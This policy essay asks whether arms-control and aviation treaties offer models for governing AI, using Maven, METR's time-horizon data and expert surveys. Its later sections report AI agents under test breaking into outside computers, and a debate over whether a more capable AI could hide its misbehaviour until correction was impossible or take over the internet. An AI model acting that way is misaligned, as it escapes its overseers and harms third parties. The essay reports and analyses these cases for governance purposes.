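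Nuclear inspectors can look for signs of military use by measuring enrichment, because no ordinary power station needs uranium at 60%. But the measurement does not show what a government intends. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of 60% uranium when Israel attacked in June 2025, enough for ten bombs if enriched a little further, yet Iran maintained that its programme was peaceful.

Similarly, a developer that has pretrained a general model has already done most of the work of building a military one, and can adapt it with far less computing power. But unlike uranium enrichment, which raises the concentration of uranium-235, this adaptation doesn't raise any quantity that an inspector could sample.

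### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

The CWC handles dual use by defining chemical weapons according to their purpose. Under its "general purpose criterion", every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The CWC therefore allows police to use tear gas on rioters but prohibits armies from using it as a method of warfare.

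The three lists of chemicals mainly determine which plants must make declarations and receive routine inspections. The ban is much wider. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because water companies and factories use it in huge amounts, but dropping it on people is a violation. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had done so at Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The ban also covers chemicals that the negotiators had never heard of. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the strictest list only in 2019, the year after the attack in the English city of Salisbury, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

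This part of the CWC would transfer to AI quite easily as law. A treaty could forbid anyone to build or run an AI system for certain purposes, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, and the ban would cover future models. The ban would be much harder to enforce. A chemical inspector can infer purpose from quantity, since a laboratory has no peaceful need for a tonne of sarin. No comparable quantity reveals a model's purpose, so an inspector would need other evidence, such as the data used to adapt the model, the instructions it receives, and whether its outputs go to a weapon.

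### How older regimes leave the military out

ICAO avoids the problem by not regulating military aviation. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention limits the treaty to civil aircraft and excludes those used in military, customs and police services. This classification depends on how a state uses an aircraft rather than on its design. The convention therefore covers an airline's Boeing 737 but not the US Navy's P-8 patrol plane, which is a modified 737. States promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military, customs and police aircraft.

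The nuclear regime has two such gaps. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons programmes away from inspectors, and other states may withdraw material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses, chiefly submarine fuel. A state that does so must still tell the IAEA how much and what kind of material it has withdrawn. No state has yet used this provision, but Australia and Brazil, which both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, have begun talks with the agency about it.

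The European Union has already copied the exclusion in its AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion does little harm in aviation, because military aircraft pose only a modest risk to passengers. It could do far more harm in AI, since a government could escape a limit on frontier training by moving the project to its defence ministry. A partial remedy, based on the submarine provision, would be for governments to keep military computing secret but declare how many chips they had set aside for it.

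### Claude in the Maven targeting system

A 2026 case shows how little separates civilian and military uses of AI. Palantir, an American data company, supplies the Pentagon with the Maven Smart System, which combines classified data and helps officers choose and rank targets. Capital Brief relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven during the war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, on 28 February.

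One strike that day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its findings. O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but also cites former officials who say the AI systems largely worked as programmed. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He said this kind of use did not break Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. If the developer could not tell how the Pentagon had used its model, an outside inspector with less access would have struggled too.

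Anthropic in effect tried to write its own rule based on purpose. It wanted contract terms that kept its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

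The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's AI with products including newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which millions of civilians also use. Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, Maven did not depend on a model made specially for military use. The wider move was slow, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's idea of integration. In September, more than six months after the blacklisting, a Pentagon official told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved. Vincent reports that another official still pays for Claude at home and uses it there to do four hours' worth of office work in 20 minutes.

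No leading American developer is purely civilian. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes with uses ranging from "warfighting" to logistics.

An Iran-linked user apparently tried to use the same model, Claude, to target American naval forces, CBS News reports in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Anthropic found out because it monitors its own service. It says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it disrupted every operation described there. Records of what people ask a model can therefore reveal a military purpose that the weights do not. An agency could use these records, but it would not get them from a classified network, and they may not exist for an open-weight model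 on somebody's own computer.

### Regulating capability or scale instead

An agency would not need to tell civilian AI from military AI if it applied the same limit to everyone, much as OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023. Inspectors would only have to establish whether a training run exceeded 10^27 operations, or whether a model could help a novice make a nerve agent. If the main fear is a system that escapes human control, it matters little whether an army or a company built it.

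This reply works for limits on frontier training, but it leaves out much of what people fear from military AI:

- **Small models.** A program that recognises vehicles in drone video can be trained on a single server. Horowitz and Kahn also warn that if open models just behind the frontier prove good enough for core military functions, such as autonomous systems and intelligence, it will not be enough to control the leading companies and their hardware.
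- **Approved models in new settings.** Nothing in the published accounts of Minab suggests that a less capable model would have spared the school. A test before release cannot show whether an officer will later give the model an old map.
- **Skills with good uses.** A model that finds security holes helps both the defenders who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. A cap on the skill takes it from both, which is what the CWC's criterion was designed to avoid. Horowitz and Kahn add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build terrible weapons, and nobody regulates degrees as weapons. The comparison is only partly fair, since a university cannot copy a graduate a million times overnight.

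A universal limit also makes the disclosure problem worse because it would have to cover military data centres. ICAO and the NPT never imposed a comparable requirement on their most powerful members. States have sometimes accepted such intrusion in arms control, though inspections under the 1987 missile treaty lasted only for a fixed period, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. Inspectors of a military data centre might count chips and check power use without reading any files. This would show them how large a training run the site could support, but not what the site was being used for.

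Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour where they cannot regulate capabilities, and judge one another by the effects of their actions. They accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. The effects may also not reveal how an attacker used AI. At Minab, everyone could see that a missile had hit a school, and the laws of war already protect schools, whatever software an attacker uses. But nine months later the public still did not know how far the officers had relied on AI, so a rule about that reliance would have been very hard to enforce.

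## Does AI change too fast for treaties?

Even a rule that inspectors can enforce is of little use if it is out of date by the time governments agree to it. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI spreads so easily that its governance must work at "software speed", and that treaties like those used for arms control may be too slow. Some supporters of an international agency share this worry. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls for an eventual agency like the IAEA, but also for quicker steps in the meantime, arguing that the world cannot wait for another "decade-long ratification arc".

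The IAEA was set up faster than that. Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the statute took effect in July 1957. That was still almost twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

### How long the older treaties took

| Technology | Early milestones | First major agreement | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fission discovered 1938, first bomb 1945 | IAEA, 1957 (12 years after the bomb) | NPT, 1968 (23 years) |
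| Long-range missiles | German V-2 1944, first intercontinental missile 1957 | US–Soviet limits on launchers, 1972 (15 years after the intercontinental missile) | START, which cut warheads, 1991 (34 years) |
| Aircraft | First powered flight 1903 | Paris Convention, 1919 (16 years) | Chicago Convention, 1944 (41 years) |
| Poison gas | First large-scale use, at Ypres, 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 (10 years) | CWC, 1993 (78 years) |

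The quickest of these agreements came ten years after the event that prompted it. Four years have passed since ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention, so AI diplomacy is not late by the standards of the older technologies. The objection therefore depends on AI leaving diplomats less time than those technologies did.

Diplomats can also work faster than the long gaps suggest. Delegates wrote the Chicago Convention in five weeks. In 1963, after five years of failed talks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took ten days to finish a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones. Ratification takes longer. The Chicago Convention took effect more than two years after the conference, and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after it opened for signature.

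Most of the delay came before governments were willing to agree, and their willingness can fade. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the great powers seriously considered international control of atomic weapons only between about 1944 and 1951.

### How fast AI is moving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of AI's pace. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. Agents fail more often as the tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures how long the task would take a person, and the agent may finish much sooner.

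The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon of the best public models has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours now.

Suppose that governments take three years to negotiate an AI treaty. If the trend held, the horizon would grow as follows:

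36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10 doublings, and 2^10 = 1,024

A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 27,600 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow 35-fold over the same negotiation.

The doubling time is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and it never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would still change the three-year multiple to about 550 or 2,200. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

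An AI system with a thousandfold longer time horizon isn't necessarily a thousand times more capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons came from this easier range.

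The trend also comes from tasks with checkable answers, and AI is weaker elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September at an 80% success rate. The companies' own figures are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, or 133 and 177 times smaller. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

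Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do 14 years of a researcher's work unaided, but they are less reassuring about some of the dangers a treaty might cover. Hacking resembles the tasks on which AI has improved fastest, because an attack on a computer network either works or fails. Negotiators should probably expect AI's skill at tasks with checkable results to change greatly during the talks, and its skill at tasks that depend on judgement to change less predictably.

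### Nuclear weapons changed quickly too

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device of about 10 megatons, nearly 700 times as powerful. The maximum yield had doubled about every nine months, not far from METR's older doubling rate for AI. In October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

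Yield overstates how much more destructive bombs became, much as time horizons may overstate AI progress. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so the Soviet bomb could flatten about 220 times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody has tested a larger bomb since, because armed forces had little use for one.

Advances in nuclear weapons did not make inspection obsolete. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so it still depends on the materials that IAEA inspectors count. The inspectors do not have to know how powerful the latest weapons are, because their rules concern these materials, which changed more slowly than the weapons did.

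### The warheads that the 1972 limits missed

Missile treaties had more trouble keeping up with technology. When the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting long-range missiles in November 1969, the United States had already flight-tested a missile that could release several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The first of these missiles entered service in June 1970, while the talks continued.

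Each side offered to ban multiple warheads on terms the other would not accept. The American offer required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet offer allowed testing to continue, so Soviet engineers could have caught up. The 1972 agreement instead froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, and let each side put more warheads on each missile.

By the late 1970s, the United States had 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. These roughly 1,050 missiles could strike about 6,600 separate targets without breaking the limit on launchers. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973 and soon fitted them to larger missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

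Negotiators had known about multiple warheads from the start, so the technology did not take them by surprise. The United States did not want to give up its lead, and neither side could easily verify a ban. Rapid deployment made verification harder, because satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo.

### How treaties keep up

Treaty drafters learned to put the rules most likely to change where governments could amend them without a new treaty. The Chicago Convention leaves almost all rules on building and flying aircraft to technical annexes, which ICAO's council can change by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of states objects, and no parliament has to ratify it. As a result, a convention written in the age of propeller planes still works for jets.

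Amending the convention itself takes far longer. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members took eight months to adopt an article against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The article took effect only in 1998, when enough of them had ratified it.

A typical ICAO standard takes about two years from proposal to effect, but the council can act much faster. In February 2016 it banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger planes from 1 April, less than six weeks later. The ban came more than five years after a cargo plane carrying such batteries caught fire and crashed in Dubai, so most of the delay was in reaching the decision.

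The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, allows its members to tighten existing limits on harmful chemicals by vote. A new limit binds even members that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them. The treaty originally required members to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1999. In 1990 members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. A limit on AI training would need similar revisions, but governments would have to accept being outvoted. Many treaties don't let a vote bind members that oppose it. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, for example, binds only the states that separately agree to it.

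The European Union's AI Act has already needed this flexibility. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, in November 2022, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before the law took effect in August 2024. They also let the Commission change the compute threshold for "systemic risk" unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

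### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons lists

A single opposing vote can block an amendment to the CWC's main text, but members can change its lists of chemicals by a simpler procedure. They had never done so before March 2018, when a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury. The OPCW's scientific advisers had discussed Novichoks in 2011, but nobody could then confirm which of the published chemical structures were genuine (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

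The change went through these steps:

1. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of nerve agents to the strictest list. The OPCW's director-general evaluated the proposal by mid-December.
2. On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council approved it by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. Members then had 90 days to object.
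3. On 25 February the council rejected a rival Russian package of five changes, largely because OPCW staff judged that one of them did not qualify for the list.
4. On 9 April Russia objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals then had to go to the full conference of members.
5. On 27 November the conference adopted the Western proposal and a modified Russian one together. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the decision on the Western text.
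6. The new list took effect in June 2020, after a waiting period that Costanzi Research gives as 180 days from the formal notification.

This took 20 months from the first proposal and 27 from the attack. Without the objections in April, it would have taken about a year. Kelle calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation in a sea of political gridlock", because members were bitterly divided over Syria at the time. The OPCW did not begin adding the new agents to the reference data its laboratories use until March 2021.

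In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent not on any of the lists. The CWC's general ban still covered the poisoning, but the lists were already out of date.

The table shows how much AI time horizons would grow during delays like these if either of METR's trends continued:

| Process | Time taken | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
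|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO battery ban, decision to effect | 39 days | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, notice to effect | 6 months | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| Novichok listing, proposal to effect | 20 months | 47-fold | 7-fold |
| Typical ICAO standard | 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| First US–Soviet missile limits, talks only | 30 months | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| IAEA, proposal to statute in force | 44 months | 4,800-fold | 78-fold |

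Only the first two processes are quick enough for a rule that depends on what the newest models can do. Both came after governments had agreed on the aim and built an institution they trusted to handle the details. An AI agency could copy the procedures, but it would not start with that agreement.

Governments can arrange to share information faster than they can agree on rules. Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses borders, and that major economies sign agreements to notify one another of incidents. It estimates that such agreements could start within months. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is a step in this direction.

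### Can rules rest on chip factories and data centres?

A treaty could regulate the hardware behind AI models instead of trying to keep up with each new model. Hatz describes several proposals of this kind, including Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Under his plan, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict the supply of key inputs to countries that did not join.

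Chip factories change slowly. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A treaty that gave inspectors access to such factories would still be current when it took effect, and the inspectors would have years of warning before a new one opened.

Data centres can be built quickly. In 2024 xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a working site with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. An agreement that listed individual sites would soon be incomplete, but one that covered every site above a certain power supply would not need changing each time a company built another.

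Inspectors would therefore have something stable to count in the hardware, but the limit itself would go out of date, because the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 10-fold a year on the estimates already described. Missile silos were also slow to build and easy to count, and the 1972 agreement still failed to limit the number of warheads. A cap on chips alone could similarly fail to limit what AI systems can do.

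Regular revision could repair much of this. If an agency could adjust its compute limit every six months, as the Montreal Protocol's members can adjust theirs, better algorithms would make the limit at most about three times too loose between revisions. If the agency took 20 months, as the OPCW did with Novichok, the limit could become almost 50 times too loose at the faster rate. The reply therefore works for inspection, provided the treaty's main text does not fix the threshold at which a rule applies.

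### If AI speeds up AI research

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. There is now evidence of acceleration at one leading company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week study inside Anthropic, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Counting models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

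METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If the doubling time for horizons halved again to 1.8 months, horizons would double twenty times during a three-year negotiation, a millionfold increase. They would then reach thousands of years of human work, and the measure would no longer mean much. The procedures for updating treaties offer a more useful comparison. The Novichok process would span about eleven doublings instead of fewer than six, and horizons would grow tenfold even in the Montreal Protocol's six months.

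Hardware growth would not speed up as much, because builders still have to pour concrete and connect power lines. Inspectors could keep counting chips, but they would learn less from the count about what a developer could do. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so an agency that watched only training compute would probably have missed it. The need for chips would still limit the pace somewhat, since AI agents doing research use them too.

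Acceleration would also appear inside companies before they released the resulting models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A treaty that took effect once research reached a certain speed would need inspectors to see the kind of figures that Anthropic withheld.

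## Can states agree on limits before a disaster has shown the harm?

Governments are unlikely to force companies to hand over figures like those Anthropic withheld unless those governments agree that the danger is serious. Critics of the nuclear model, including Afina and Lewis, doubt that governments will agree in time, because AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

### How disasters have led to rules

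Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the fallout. In mid-May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international early-warning system. Government experts met at the IAEA in July and drafted two conventions in four weeks. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One obliges states to notify others of an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The other covers how states ask for and provide emergency help.

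The experts worked quickly partly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. Rules on running reactors safely took much longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994. It relies on members reviewing one another's reports and has no inspectors or penalties.

A disaster that stays in one place has less effect on diplomacy. In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, far more than died in the months after Chernobyl. Several countries tightened their own laws, but the 1993 treaty on preventing major industrial accidents has only about twenty parties.

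*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, argues that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight alone. In its account, a crisis makes inaction harder to defend and weakens the people who would normally block a decision. Whether new rules follow then depends on four things: how leaders describe the event, whether anyone has the accepted authority to act, whether institutions exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players want the same thing.

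Their three case studies turned out very differently:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hit every major economy at once. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed new rules on bank capital.
- **WannaCry**, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had responsibility for the problem.
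- **COVID-19** caused between 19 and 36 million excess deaths, and governments mostly went their own way.

The deadliest of the three crises led to the least coordination, so the scale of the harm does not explain how much states coordinated. Wilkinson and colleagues put more weight on whether the harm falls on all the major powers alike and whether institutions already exist. They studied only crises, so their cases cannot show how often states agree without one.

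### Agreement without disaster, and disaster without agreement

Even after Hiroshima, states did not immediately agree on international control of nuclear technology. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. No government at the talks doubted what the bomb could do, but the Soviet Union refused the plan because neither it nor the United States trusted the other to give up its advantages.

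States have also agreed on rules before the harm occurred, with mixed results. At The Hague in 1899, Germany and other powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had yet fired such projectiles in war. In April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder was not a projectile.

The ozone treaties did much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. States adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a loss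 nobody had predicted.

The Vienna convention required states to do research and exchange data, but not to make cuts. Binding cuts came with the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when governments knew about the Antarctic hole but scientists had not yet settled its cause. The ozone case is therefore strong evidence that states can set up a framework on the basis of a theory, but weaker evidence that they will accept costly limits before they have observed anything alarming.

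Blinding lasers are the clearest case of a weapon banned before a disaster. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Several countries had worked on such weapons, but no army had used them on a large scale. Doctors already knew from laboratory accidents how lasers damage the retina, so the mechanism was not in dispute. Armed forces also gave up little, because they could keep the lasers they used to measure distance and guide bombs.

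AI offers one modest example of agreement before a disaster. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No AI system had come close to launching one, and neither leader gave up anything he wanted. A cap on frontier training would be much harder to agree on in advance, because it would restrict a product that both countries consider vital and because experts have not agreed on how the worst harm would happen.

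### How far experts agree in 2026

The closest thing states have to a shared account of AI risks is the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, though nobody has good data on how common they are. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make such a weapon. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

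Expert estimates of the danger from AI are high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous reasons. For 18 of the risks, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no extra precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical precautions.

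These figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of damage, or comparable social harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is only about twelve times the estimated cost of WannaCry. If the 24 risks were independent, the experts' estimates would imply roughly a 90% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The implied chance is lower because the risks overlap a lot. Even so, many of the experts were probably thinking of something well short of human extinction.

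Researchers also differ about which AI risks worry them most. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not their main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This does not contradict the other survey, since a person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud. People can also support the same limit for different reasons. By November, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

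### "Normal technology" and the question of warnings

The best-known sceptics of catastrophe are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both helped with the *International AI Safety Report*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, and reject the idea that it will suddenly far surpass human abilities.

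In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against "extraordinary" government intervention. They define this as measures that restrict activity because of harms people expect but have not seen, burden companies that did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They accept that such measures are sometimes right but want stronger justification for them. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against particular dangers such as cyberattacks.

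In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, wrongly trusted companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

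They still think events support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding it. If they are right, AI will produce small, visible failures before large ones, and governments can learn from these without a disaster like Chernobyl. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. Its forecasters reject the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that outside controls can make AI safe even if its goals are wrong. They think a more capable system might hide its misbehaviour until correction was no longer possible, so the absence of a disaster would be weak evidence of safety.

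The summer's incidents did not settle this dispute. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the legal scholar Kate Klonick drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the trouble was self-serving hype from companies, which steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. An incident that outsiders can explain by carelessness gives governments a weaker shared reason to act than a nuclear explosion did.

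It did move people inside the industry. Altman said OpenAI had paused training and that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Amodei also called for a slower pace, warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). In July 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They were not yet asking for a limit.

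American voters seem receptive to limits. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same of competing with China. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because of China. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 61% of 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had already reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership. They answered before the summer's incidents.

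### Which harms would persuade which states

An agreement needs the support of particular governments, and different kinds of harm would frighten different ones.

An accident is the easiest case to discuss, because nobody has to accuse anyone of bad intentions. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine a failure at the main AI providers that spreads through banks, hospitals and food distribution. Countries that rely on foreign models would probably want prompt warning and common safety standards, as the Soviet Union's neighbours did after Chernobyl. The developers' home governments might prefer to leave the matter to their own courts. The financial crisis brought the major powers together because their banks were connected. American and Chinese AI are much less connected, and a fault in a model that China's banks do not use would give Beijing little reason to accept limits.

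Misuse of a technology by terrorists or criminals threatens every government, so even rivals have a common interest in preventing it. In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the danger easier to imagine, although the hijackers used none of these weapons. Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), sees a similar common interest in AI. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026), he writes that the two countries appear to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models from malign actors. Countries without such models may be less enthusiastic about controls that also keep the technology from them.

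Misuse by a state divides governments, because the victim wants rules while the accused denies responsibility. In 2025 Anthropic said that hackers very likely sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI to target about 30 companies and government agencies. An American official might see this as a reason to restrict China's access to AI, while a Chinese official might see it as a pretext for those restrictions.

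Loss of control should worry the United States and China most, since they have the most capable systems and would probably suffer first. But the early evidence would appear inside a company, where a rival government could not check it and might suspect a trick to slow its own AI development. Leaders may also fear losing the race more than losing control of their own systems. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Smaller states have less to lose from a limit, so they are easier to persuade, but a limit that only they accepted would restrain very few developers.

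The number of governments that have to agree depends on how far the technology spreads. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 46% expected that only a few actors would still be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would be able to.

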